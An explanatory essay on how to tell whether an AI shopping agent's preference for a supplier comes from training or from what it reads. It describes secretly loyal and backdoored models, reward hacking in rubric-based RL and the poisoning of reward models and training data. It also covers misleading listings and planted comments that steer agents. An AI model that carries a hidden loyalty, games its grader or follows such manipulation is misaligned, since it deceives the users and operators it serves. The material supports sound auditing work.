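# Telling whether an AI agent's preference was trained in or caused by its inputs

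## What does it mean for an agent's preference to come from training or from its inputs?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by reading text, calling outside programs (its tools) and choosing among options for a user. Agents now pick products, book hotels and select research papers. Sometimes an agent keeps choosing the same seller, tool or party even though the alternatives are just as good. Training may have built this preference into the model, or something the agent read at the time of the choice may have caused it. "Preference" here means a pattern in choices and doesn't imply wants or feelings.

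Suppose a company's purchasing agent has to buy printer paper, and five suppliers offer the same paper at the same price and delivery time. The company runs the task 100 times, shuffling the order of the list, and the agent picks supplier C in 70 of the runs. An agent with no preference would pick each supplier about 20 times, give or take four, so luck does not explain the result. The agent's training may have rewarded purchases from supplier C, or the agent may be giving a lot of weight to a sentence on C's web page that mentions an industry award, and the purchase records would look the same in both cases.

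### How an agent arrives at a choice

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The weights stay fixed while the agent works, but the context changes from one decision to the next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has as input when it produces output.

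OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes how an agent works in a loop. A message at the start lists the available tools, with some documentation for each. The model calls a tool by writing a message addressed to it. The application adds the tool's response to the conversation and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. To generate each token, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same agent with the same context can therefore pick supplier C in one run and supplier D in the next, so a single purchase is weak evidence of the agent's preference.

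Many people write the text that an agent reads:

| Part of the context | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The model's provider and the developer of the application |
| User request | The task | The user |
| Tool descriptions | Each tool's name, explanatory text and parameter list | The maker of the tool; the developer decides which tools to connect |
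| Retrieved pages | Listings, reviews, articles | Website owners, and anyone who can post on their sites |
| Tool results | Search results, prices, database records | The tool's operator, and whoever supplied the data |
| Message history | The agent's earlier output | The agent, though a developer can insert messages that it never wrote |
| Stored memories | Notes from earlier sessions | The agent, drawing on whatever it read at the time |

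Outside companies supply many of the tools agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. So text written by strangers can reach an agent in tool descriptions as well as in web pages.

There may be no single party who sees all of an agent's inputs. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of system and developer messages, and that developers may not know what is in the system messages OpenAI adds. The *Model Spec* also ranks the sources of inputs by authority. Tool outputs and quoted text have none by default, so the model should ignore a command it finds on a web page. But the purchasing agent still has to take prices and ratings from the pages it reads, and a page can sway its choice without giving a command.

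### Three ideal patterns

The choice depends on both the weights and the context. We write P(model, context) for the probability that a given model picks supplier C after reading a given context, which we can estimate by running the model repeatedly. The test compares two models in two contexts. The suspect model is the one that chose C 70% of the time, and the reference model is one believed not to have the preference, such as a copy saved earlier in training. The original context is the one in which the preference appeared. The neutral context keeps the task and all five supplier names but removes or evens out the material suspected of causing the preference, such as the sentence about the award.

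That gives four cells. The figures below are invented, with 20% as the rate for an agent that has no preference.

| Model and context | Preference follows the model | Preference follows the context | Preference needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(suspect, original) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| P(suspect, neutral) | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| P(reference, original) | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| P(reference, neutral) | 20% | 20% | 20% |

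The first row, which is all the company has seen, is the same in every column. Running the suspect model in a neutral context is a natural next test, but it leaves the last two columns tied. Only the reference model in the original context separates a page that would sway any model from a page that sets off something particular to this one. In arithmetic, take the effect of the original context on the suspect model and subtract its effect on the reference model: [P(suspect, original) − P(suspect, neutral)] − [P(reference, original) − P(reference, neutral)]. The result is zero in the first two patterns and 50 points in the third. (How to estimate the four cells with real runs is a matter of its own.)

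A real agent's preference rarely comes only from training or only from inputs. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models the same eight fitness watches in a mock shop. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it only about 25% of the time. The listings were identical, so the gap of about 20 points comes from the models. But all three models chose the Fitbit more often than the 12.5% that an even split would give. The watches were real products of differing merit, so the models may have favored this one just because it or its listing was good.

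A context effect is also easy to produce. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand every time. When one invented brand's description gained authority-style copy, such as a claim of clinical evidence, the real brand's share fell to 19.8%, although the products and models were the same.

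Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, deliberately built an example of the pattern that needs both training and input. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts in favor of one politician, but only when the user showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations where this condition was present and about 2% where it was absent. Their definition matches the third column because it requires a measurable rise, relative to a baseline model, in outputs favoring the principal (the person or organization whose interests the preference serves), and only when the condition is present.

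Their results also show why the reference model has to be tested in the original context. In one test, an automated auditor was given the politician's identity and the condition, and it pressed the models directly. The smallest trained model showed loyal-looking behavior in 40% of 20 audits, and the untrained version of that model did so in 70%. Someone who tested only the trained model would have attributed the behavior to training, although the questioning could produce it on its own.

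Even a preference that follows the model needs at least the supplier's name in the context to act on, so the neutral context keeps the names. P(model, context) describes one decision with the context held fixed, but in a live run the agent's early steps help determine what it reads later. A model trained to favor supplier C might search for C by name, fill its context with C's pages, and leave a record in which the pages appear to have caused the preference.

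Du and colleagues worked out a more general measure of how far a context moves a model. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) they compare the model's probabilities for every possible answer a to a question q, with and without a context c. Their persuasion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ], summed over all answers a.

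A score of zero means the context changed nothing. If the award sentence raises supplier C from 20% to 70% and the other four share the rest equally, the score is about 0.58 in natural-log units. Averaging this score over many contexts gives a susceptibility score, which measures how easily contexts move the model's answers about a given person, place or brand. Both scores count movement in any direction, including away from supplier C. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a successor that measures movement toward a chosen target.

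Du and colleagues found, in a close look at one model, that contexts had less effect on answers about things that were common in its training data. But a preference can lie in the weights and still be weak, as the preference for famous brands seems to be in shopping. Chu and Hou estimate that a rating lead of less than a tenth of a star was enough for an invented brand to win half of its contests with the real one.

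### Whether it lies in the weights, and whether anyone put it there

People often confuse whether a preference came from training with whether someone intended it. In Chu and Hou's study, the real brand won every trial on its name alone, so the preference for it came from what the models had learned about brands. Nobody needs to have intended that. A model that has read thousands of pages about a popular moisturizer will tend to treat it as the safe choice. This ordinary brand familiarity is in the weights, but it is not an implanted loyalty, which requires someone to deliberately train the model to favor a principal.

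Training can also create a new preference by accident. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the one that better met the shopper's requirements. They labeled the products with made-up shop names, and in 80% of the pairs one particular shop had the better product. When they later offered the models pairs that met the requirements equally well, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% before training. This is about as often as the purchasing agent chooses supplier C. The reward did not depend on the shop, but the models had learned to use its name as a shortcut for quality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can teach behavior the company did not intend.

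Someone can also deliberately shape an agent's preference entirely through its context. A seller may practice generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. A provider could add a biasing line to the system prompt, though OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. However, an honest reviewer who praises supplier C may shift the agent's choice just as far without thinking about AI at all. The four-cell comparison helps locate the source of a preference, but identifying a motive requires other evidence, such as training records.

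### Secret loyalty

The most worrying preference is one that someone trained in on purpose and then hid. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Disclosure matters because governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with an overt loyalty, such as one that a developer writes into its published rules.

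*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the post accompanying the paper, requires someone to have "intentionally caused" the model to serve the principal. The paper's abstract does not mention intent. Whether some cases count as secret loyalties depends on this difference. For example, in 2025 the chatbot Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, behavior that its developer xAI called unintended. The stricter wording seems better, since without it an undisclosed habit of recommending a famous moisturizer would come close to qualifying.

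Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty needs a trigger, such as a password or a particular signal in the environment, while a model with a broad one assesses every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action breadth is the range of things the model then does, from one fixed act to whatever it judges most useful. A purchasing agent that orders from supplier C whenever a certain code appears on the order form is narrow on both dimensions. One that also drafts tender requirements only C can meet, and omits C's late deliveries from its reports, is broad on both. Lamerton and Roger's models show that narrow versions are feasible, but according to the post, it is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones.

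How broadly a loyalty activates also determines which column of the table it resembles. A loyalty that is always active stays with the model across inputs and shows up in neutral contexts. One with a narrow trigger requires both the model and the trigger, so a test that never includes the trigger will find nothing. Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either, because a loyalty to a company may be hard to tell from ordinary knowledge about that company, according to the same post.

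### Why the origin decides the repair

If supplier C's lead comes from the model's weights, it will remain even after C's web page is removed from the search results, so the company has to retrain or replace the model. If the lead comes from the page, retraining may be wasted, because the next model will read the same page and may respond the same way. The company then has to filter or remove the source.

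Song and colleagues tried both retraining and prompting to reduce preferences for well-known shops. Before retraining, their three small models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of evenly matched pairs. After training on data in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, the models chose it in 50% to 52%. In a separate test on five models, the researchers changed only the system prompt. Telling the agent that the shop had no bearing on price changed how often it chose the favored shop by little more than one point. Telling it that the less favored shop usually had low prices lowered that rate by 7 to 23 points, but one model that had picked the favored shop 96% of the time still picked it about 74% of the time. The researchers point out that such a prompt counteracts the preference without removing its cause, and that whoever writes it must already know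 which shop the agent disfavors.

The right repair also depends on whether someone trained the preference in deliberately. An accidental shortcut calls for better-balanced training data. If someone implanted a loyalty, they had access to the training process, and retraining the model through that same compromised process could reproduce the loyalty.

A preference that depends on both training and an input is the easiest to misjudge. Suppose supplier C's page contains a phrase that triggers a trained loyalty to C. The company blocks the page, the agent's rate of choosing C drops to 20%, and the page seems to have been the whole cause. But the loyalty is still in the weights, and the agent will favor C again when another page, tool result or stored note contains the phrase.

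## How can training leave an agent favoring a product or party?

Developers build an agent by training a model to predict a very large body of text, tuning it on examples of good answers, and then letting it practice tasks and rewarding it for success. A preference for one supplier can enter at any of these stages. The practice stage matters most here because the agent's own searches, tool calls and purchases lead to reward.

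### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on the results of its own attempts. For agents this happens in a training environment, such as a copy of a shopping site with made-up stock. One round has four steps:

1. The environment presents a task, such as ordering ten reams of A4 paper for under $40.
2. The model attempts the task several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ in what they search for and whom they buy from.
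3. A grader scores each attempt. It can be a short program that checks the order, or a second language model with a list of criteria.
4. The training software changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for the last step, compares attempts at the same task. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes how GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and makes attempts below the average less likely. If five of eight attempts buy the right paper and score 1 while the other three score 0, the average is 0.625, so each success counts as +0.375 and each failure as −0.625.

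The update applies to everything the model wrote during an attempt. If the model happened to buy from supplier C in four of the five successful attempts, the update makes buying from C more likely, along with checking the price properly. Over many tasks, such coincidences should roughly even out, unless buying from C is correlated with success in the tasks themselves.

GRPO compares the scores of several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from the task when all the scores are equal. If the agent buys suitable paper in all eight attempts, each scores 1. If two of those purchases are from C and the grader adds 0.1 for C, the average rises to 1.025. The two purchases from C are then 0.075 above average and the other six are 0.025 below it, so the whole update pushes the model toward C. In its original form, GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores, so on this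 task a bonus of 0.01 would push just as hard.

### An explicit bonus

The most direct way to train an agent to favor a seller is to include the seller in the training reward. *RecLLM-R1* (2025), a method for training recommendation models with GRPO, allows a reward that combines click and conversion rates with a company's own measures, such as the share of new items. A developer could add a term for sponsored items. *AdSteer* (2026) does include a brand in its reward, which is the total commercial value of an answer's sponsored keywords divided by the answer's length, minus a penalty for distorting the model's normal word choices. AdSteer steers the wording while the model writes, so it is not evidence of a preference in the weights, but a developer could train a model on a similar reward.

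How far would a small bonus move an agent? Developers often add a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that training doesn't wreck what the model could already do. The training then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the optimum:

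new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

If p(y) is the old probability of an outcome y, q(y) the new probability and R(y) the reward, then moving a small amount of probability onto y changes the total by R(y) − β(log[q(y)/p(y)] + 1) per unit moved. At the optimum this quantity must be equal for all outcomes, since otherwise moving probability from an outcome where it is lower to one where it is higher would raise the total. So R(y) − β log[q(y)/p(y)] is a constant, and q(y) equals p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) times another constant. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that no other distribution gives as high a total, and notes that physicists call this form the Boltzmann distribution.

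The constant cancels when we compare C with everyone else. If all purchases earn the same reward except for C's bonus, then

new odds of C = old odds of C × exp(bonus / β).

A 20% share is equivalent to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. With β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.1, which is a tenth of the reward for a successful purchase, multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, a share of about 65%, which is close to the 70% in the purchasing company's records.

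| Starting share | Bonus | β | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 65% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 97% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.05 | 7% |

Developers sometimes train in several rounds, each time measuring the penalty from the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. In the 65% example, a second round would bring C to 93%.

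A bonus this small affects the agent's choice almost only when the options would otherwise score the same. If C's paper were the wrong size, buying it would score 0.1 and buying the right paper elsewhere would score 1. The difference of −0.9 multiplies C's odds by e⁻¹⁸, or about one in 66 million. The agent would still buy the right paper, so a test of task success would not reveal its preference for C.

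These figures describe training that reaches the optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. Some runs also drop the penalty, which leaves little to keep the shares from drifting. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when the grader makes mistakes, the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1 without the penalty but settles in between with any positive β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward a single outcome, and that the penalty only counteracts this. An agent might therefore come to favor one of several equally good suppliers even without a bonus for choosing it.

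No published experiment appears to have implanted a brand preference through environment reward alone. The evidence comes from related methods, some of which are quite similar.

### When one product keeps being the right answer

A scoring rule can favor C without mentioning it. If C's paper is the best buy in most training tasks, an agent that picks C without comparing the offers will score nearly as well as one that compares them, and picking C is simpler.

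The closest experiment with outcome rewards involves a tool rather than a brand. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 math problems, for which running code helps. They added a meaningless tag to every factual question, such as a line resembling a web-index label. The reward depended only on the final answer. After 30 training steps, they added the same tag to grade-school math problems, where a web search is useless. The model searched the web on 40.1% of the tagged problems and 0.9% of the untagged ones.

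The untrained model had searched on 0.1% of the tagged problems and none of the untagged ones. The tag therefore raised the search rate by about 39 points more in the trained model than in the untrained one ((40.1 − 0.9) − (0.1 − 0.0)). So plain outcome reward produced a preference that depends on both the training and the tag, although the reward made no reference to the tag. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so someone checking only the answers would probably have missed the habit.

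The habit did not always form. Code-like tags on the math problems did not make the model run code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues link this to the model's lack of progress in math. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75% during training, but its math barely improved, so it had no successful use of code to associate with the tag. The tag's meaning also mattered, since code-like tags on factual questions raised useless searches by at most 3.5 points.

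The researchers also varied how reliably one of the tags went with search. At 80%, the tag still increased useless searching on harder math problems by 11.7 points, and at 70% it had no effect. This threshold may not hold elsewhere, since they ran each condition once, on one model, with the KL penalty switched off.

Adding a second grader that subtracted 0.5 for every unnecessary tool call reduced the useless searches to almost zero. It would be hard to penalize a preference for supplier C in the same way, because buying from C is a good purchase when all five offers are equal, whereas a web search on an arithmetic problem is plainly a waste.

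Song and colleagues tested the effect of shop names using invented shops. In each training pair, one product met exactly one more of the shopper's requirements than the other, and the preferred answer always chose that product. Three versions of the training data differed only in the shop names, with a target shop offering the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. The researchers used 5,000 pairs and showed each in both orders so that a product's position could not indicate the answer.

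The test used 1,000 evenly matched product pairs from requests that the models had not seen. Every product appeared under both shop names and in both positions. The researchers counted how often the model gave the target shop's product the higher probability. They ran the test with three pairs of invented shops, then with Amazon as the target against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The ranges below cover three small models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B.

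| Training data | Invented target shop chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| Target has the better product in 50% of pairs | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| Target has the better product in 80% of pairs | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Target has the better product in 20% of pairs | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

The last row uses the same products and preferred answers as the row above it, but swapping the names produced an aversion. This even reversed the existing lead of a shop as familiar as Amazon.

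This experiment used preference pairs rather than environment rewards. Its method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the model on two finished answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The model makes no attempts of its own, calls no tools and receives no score. DPO is based on the same exp(reward/β) formula, which is a reason to expect environment training on such lopsided data to have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect would be.

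Song and colleagues also looked for source preferences in ready-made agents. They ran 12 models on live web searches for products, hotels and research papers, and compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list. Every model favored some sites and avoided others, and the models mostly agreed on which. For 10 of the 12 most frequent sites, no model favored the site while another avoided it. These preferences could outweigh quality. When the worse of two items came from a favored site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that picked just one of them took the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and domains), compared with 2% when the better item came from the favored site and the worse one from the avoided site.

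These preferences may have arisen the same way the invented ones did. Among the 20 sites that each model met most often, sites whose items met more requirements on average also tended to be favored more, with a correlation of 0.78 in shopping. But Song and colleagues say this does not establish what the models' training data contained or why the preferences arose.

In real training environments, the right answers can easily favor some options over others. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a method that collects sessions from shopping agents already in use, keeps those that ended in a purchase, and treats the item the customer bought as the right answer. A brand that sells well will therefore often be the right answer, whether it sells because of its quality, its advertising or its place in the list.

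### When the grader rewards a style

A short program can't check whether a product recommendation is well argued, so developers often have a language model grade such answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *E-GenRM* (2026) trains such a grader for shopping agents on activity histories from a shopping app. If a grader scores polished corporate prose or a familiar name a little higher, the agent receives extra reward for something the rubric doesn't list.

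In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a controlled bonus to the reward to measure its effect. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second judge looked only for a chosen feature and added 0.5 to the score when it found it. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions, for a total of eight runs.

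In six of the eight runs, the model took up the rewarded feature. The total score kept rising while the first judge's score fell or stalled. The bonus for certain words, which is the closest to a bonus for a brand name, took hold early, at around step 116 on the instructions and step 91 on the health questions. Self-praise took until steps 478 and 460. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the first 60 steps. Features that already tended to appear in good answers took hold sooner because the model also earned ordinary reward for them. This order held when they changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

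The bonus had no effect in two runs, the one for blessings in instruction tasks and the one for the fixed format in health answers. The researchers suspect that these features were so rare there that the model hardly ever received the bonus. The exp(reward/β) formula doesn't account for this because it describes the optimum, not whether training reaches it. Rarity would not be an obstacle to training a preference for supplier C, since an agent with no preference already buys from C in a fifth of its attempts and would receive the bonus from the first step.

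The planted bonuses also lowered benchmark scores. The model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark after training with the self-praise bonus, against 47.4 after training without any bonus. The bonus for certain words lowered the health score by only three points, and the score on an instruction-following test by six. A preference that affects only choices between otherwise equal options might lower scores even less.

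An earlier study, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), corrupted the reward model that graded a language model's answers during training. A standard method at the time was to train a reward model on pairs of answers that people had ranked, then train the language model to score well with the reward model. The researchers added pairs to two public datasets, making up 1% to 5% of the ranked pairs. In most of the added pairs, the preferred answer described a chosen target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or Shell, favorably in some runs and unfavorably in others. The language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the researchers trained the language model on the selected answers. They ran this cycle three times.

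The attack worked in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. The researchers counted it as working if the share of answers mentioning the target as intended trended upward and ended at 10% or more. In 10 of the 12 combinations where the aim was praise, at least 95% of answers ended up mentioning the target, even when the question was unrelated to it. The reward models still ranked ordinary pairs as accurately as before, at about 72%, so the usual check on a grader did not reveal the attack.

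This is the clearest demonstration that training on a grader's scores can put a brand into a model's output. It doesn't test environment reward alone, because the researchers also put the planted answers into the language model's first round of tuning. When a clean reward model chose among the poisoned language model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. The researchers therefore suggest getting the data for the two models from different sources. They also estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the language model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding about rare features.

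An attacker can also seek a less conspicuous effect than having a drink mentioned in every answer. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data among automatically checked tasks can plant a trigger.

### Who builds the tasks, and what they check

Whoever writes the tasks and graders decides which purchases earn reward, and this is often not the company that trains the model. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Specialized startups, older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, and the developers' own teams all build environments. Several interviewees said a task costs roughly $200 to $2,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee said a good replica of a complex product like Slack costs about $300,000. Contracts often run to six or seven figures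 a quarter.

Many of these environments imitate real businesses. Barber and Denain describe a copy of Airbnb in which the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft build replicas of popular sites. The tasks can therefore include real names with whatever prices and ratings the builder chose.

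Software companies are also natural partners for building training environments around their products, since they know those products best. OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping, and Anthropic with Benchling on biology. Barber and Denain do not know the details of these arrangements but think it likely that the partners often help create environments or tasks. This is not evidence that any partner has designed a task to win sales. But a company that writes tasks around its own product will mostly write tasks that can be done with it, and that may be enough to create the kind of link that Song and colleagues trained into their models.

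Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. They also check difficulty, since a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts. They said the hardest part is keeping quality up while producing more tasks. Barber and Denain do not report anyone counting how often the right answers favor each company's products, though some developers may do this without having mentioned it.

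The checks they do describe would not catch the problem. A task in which supplier C has the cheapest suitable paper can be sound, well graded and suitably hard, and so can 800 more like it. The slant appears only when someone counts how often each supplier is the right answer across the whole collection. Song and colleagues' 50% condition suggests that balancing these counts would remove much of the effect. Balancing would not help if the grader gives higher scores to C's style. Checking for that requires swapping the names in otherwise identical answers and comparing the scores.

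### When promotional pages become training data

A seller can get text into a model's training data without access to the training process, because developers collect much of that data from the web. A page written to sway today's shopping agents can therefore also become training data for a later model. It is uncertain how much a handful of pages can shift a large model, but extra pretraining on text about one tool can make a model call that tool more often.

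Training data based on public votes could also lead an agent to favor a product. One of the two datasets in *Best-of-Venom* consists of about 349,000 preference pairs derived from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. People who organize votes for posts that praise a product could affect such data without knowing it exists.

Training on purchase records may be the most direct way to leave an agent favoring a product. Suppose the sentence about an industry award on product C's page raises C's share of purchases to 70%, and the developer trains the next agent on sessions that ended in a purchase. Choosing C is then the right answer in 70% of the training tasks. If the new agent learns to associate C's name with success, it will favor C even after the seller deletes the sentence. Song and colleagues briefly warn that agents' selections could strengthen existing preferences if those selections are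 used in training.

If the agent and the reference model learned from the same web pages or purchase records, both may favor C in the original context and in the neutral one. All four cells would then show a high rate, and subtracting them would give zero, as if training had played no part. To reveal this kind of preference, the reference model has to predate the promotion.

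## How do web pages and shop listings change what an agent chooses?

An agent with no trained preference for supplier C can still choose C in 70% of runs because of something it read, such as C's product page, a forum post that C paid for, or search results in which the marketplace ranked C first. None of these changes the agent's weights, so the agent should stop favoring C once the material is out of its context.

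### From the request to the purchase

When the agent gets a request for ten reams of A4 paper, it writes some search queries, and a search system returns candidate pages or listings. A ranking model then shortens or reorders the set. The agent's language model reads what is left, compares the offers and makes a choice. Outsiders can act at nearly every step:

| Step | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
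| Writing the searches | Very little at the time of use |
| Finding candidates | Publish more pages, or post on pages that searches already return |
| Ranking | Rewrite a listing to suit the ranking model; a marketplace can also set the order itself |
| Comparing and choosing | Change the wording, leave out drawbacks, add badges, delay the full price |

The weights can affect the first step, the search, because a model that favors C may search for it by name. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that brands already in the model's knowledge appeared in AI search engines' own queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% for other brands. Brand knowledge also affects ranking. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), a page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand name than under an invented one.

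Generative engine optimization (GEO) includes both honest and misleading practices. A seller can replace a slogan with the paper's weight and brightness. It can also shift the emphasis by leaving out a three-week delivery time while keeping every statement true, or pay people to praise C on sites that look independent. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that optimization and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. A manipulative page may contain no false statements and no commands to the model, in which case a fact-checking filter would miss it.

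### Rewriting a listing

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) measured what a seller gains by rewriting a listing while keeping its facts. They collected 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. In each of 2,000 test cases, they had a language model rewrite one randomly chosen listing and left the other nine unchanged. A ranking model ordered the ten products before and after the rewrite. The score is the old position minus the new one, so +1 means the product moved up one place. The five ranking models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick.

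Common marketing advice mostly failed. The researchers wrote fifteen rewriting prompts, each built around one idea, such as adding an FAQ or using technical terms. An advertising style cost the product between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. An authoritative tone lowered it on all five. (The authority-style copy in Chu and Hou's skincare study worked very well, but it added a claim of clinical evidence, whereas these rewrites had to keep to the facts.)

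The researchers then had a language model revise each prompt repeatedly, using the measured changes in rank as feedback. The fifteen prompts had little in common at first but ended up much alike, with instructions for the rewriter to match the wording to what buyers are likely to ask, include keywords, make the text easy to scan and keep the facts unchanged.

This one strategy carried over between engines, but its benefit varied in size. With Llama 4 Maverick as the ranking model, 14 of the 15 revised prompts moved products up, by as much as 0.67 of a place. With GPT-5, which was not used in the revising, only four did, and the largest gain was 0.11. No revised prompt gained more than about 0.3 of a place on average across the five models. A one-sentence request to GPT-5 or Claude to improve the listing gained more, about 0.56, so much of the revision's benefit came from repairing prompts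 that had been doing harm.

Gains of this size are unlikely to take supplier C from 20% to 70%, but misleading text can have a much larger effect. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 600 recommendation cases covering six kinds of product, including office chairs and baby monitors. In each case they chose three products that suited the user less well than the best one, often because the products failed a stated requirement. They rewrote one seller-controlled page about one of these products at a time and left truthful sources about that product in the context. As a control, they also rewrote the page in the same ten-line format but kept its true claims and the product's main drawback.

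The table gives the share of runs in which the flawed product reached the model's top three recommendations:

| Model | Original page | Truthful rewrite | Misleading rewrite (average of eight kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5.8% | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4% | 12.7% | 90.9% |

A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, went from 4.6% with the truthful rewrite to 72.6% with the misleading ones. A page that combined every technique produced the biggest increase, 83.2 points on Devstral.

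Some of the misleading pages made no false claim about whether the product met the user's needs. One left out the drawback and presented the rest as questions and answers. Another emphasized awards and popularity. Each brought Gemma's rate to about 80%. Six of the eight kinds of page contained no hidden commands to the model, and telling the models to ignore commands in their sources changed the rates by three points at most. Making them list the evidence for and against each claim before ranking helped much more, but the flawed product still reached the top three in 39% to 73% of runs.

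Bagga and colleagues got more reassuring results when they instructed ranking models to flag manipulative listings and rank them lower. Of the fourteen manipulative styles they tested, including fake awards and invented statistics, those the models flagged most also tended to rank worst. When an optimizer searched for manipulation that would rank well without being flagged, its prompts drifted toward plain factual prose.

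The two findings are consistent if models are better at detecting exaggeration than omission. Most of the styles in E-GEO relied on exaggeration, while Wen and colleagues wrote text to work around each product's particular weakness. The models also differed, and three of the four in SafeGEO were small open ones.

In SafeGEO, four models from four developers all moved the same way, by 68 to 78 points on average. This is the paper's most useful result for telling where a preference came from, because it is the pattern expected of a preference that follows the context.

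### Praise on other people's pages

A seller can also put its message on a site that it doesn't own. Although a deep-research agent runs many searches to write a report with citations, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that the searches keep returning the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated content, such as Reddit threads and YouTube pages, made up 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. For one product-comparison topic, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions.

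The researchers then simulated a planted comment. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine and added about 13 words promoting an invented company or product to the search result for one frequently retrieved page. The live web stayed as it was. Because no report named the invention unless the altered result had reached the agent, the overall rate is a product of two others:

P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named | page returned).

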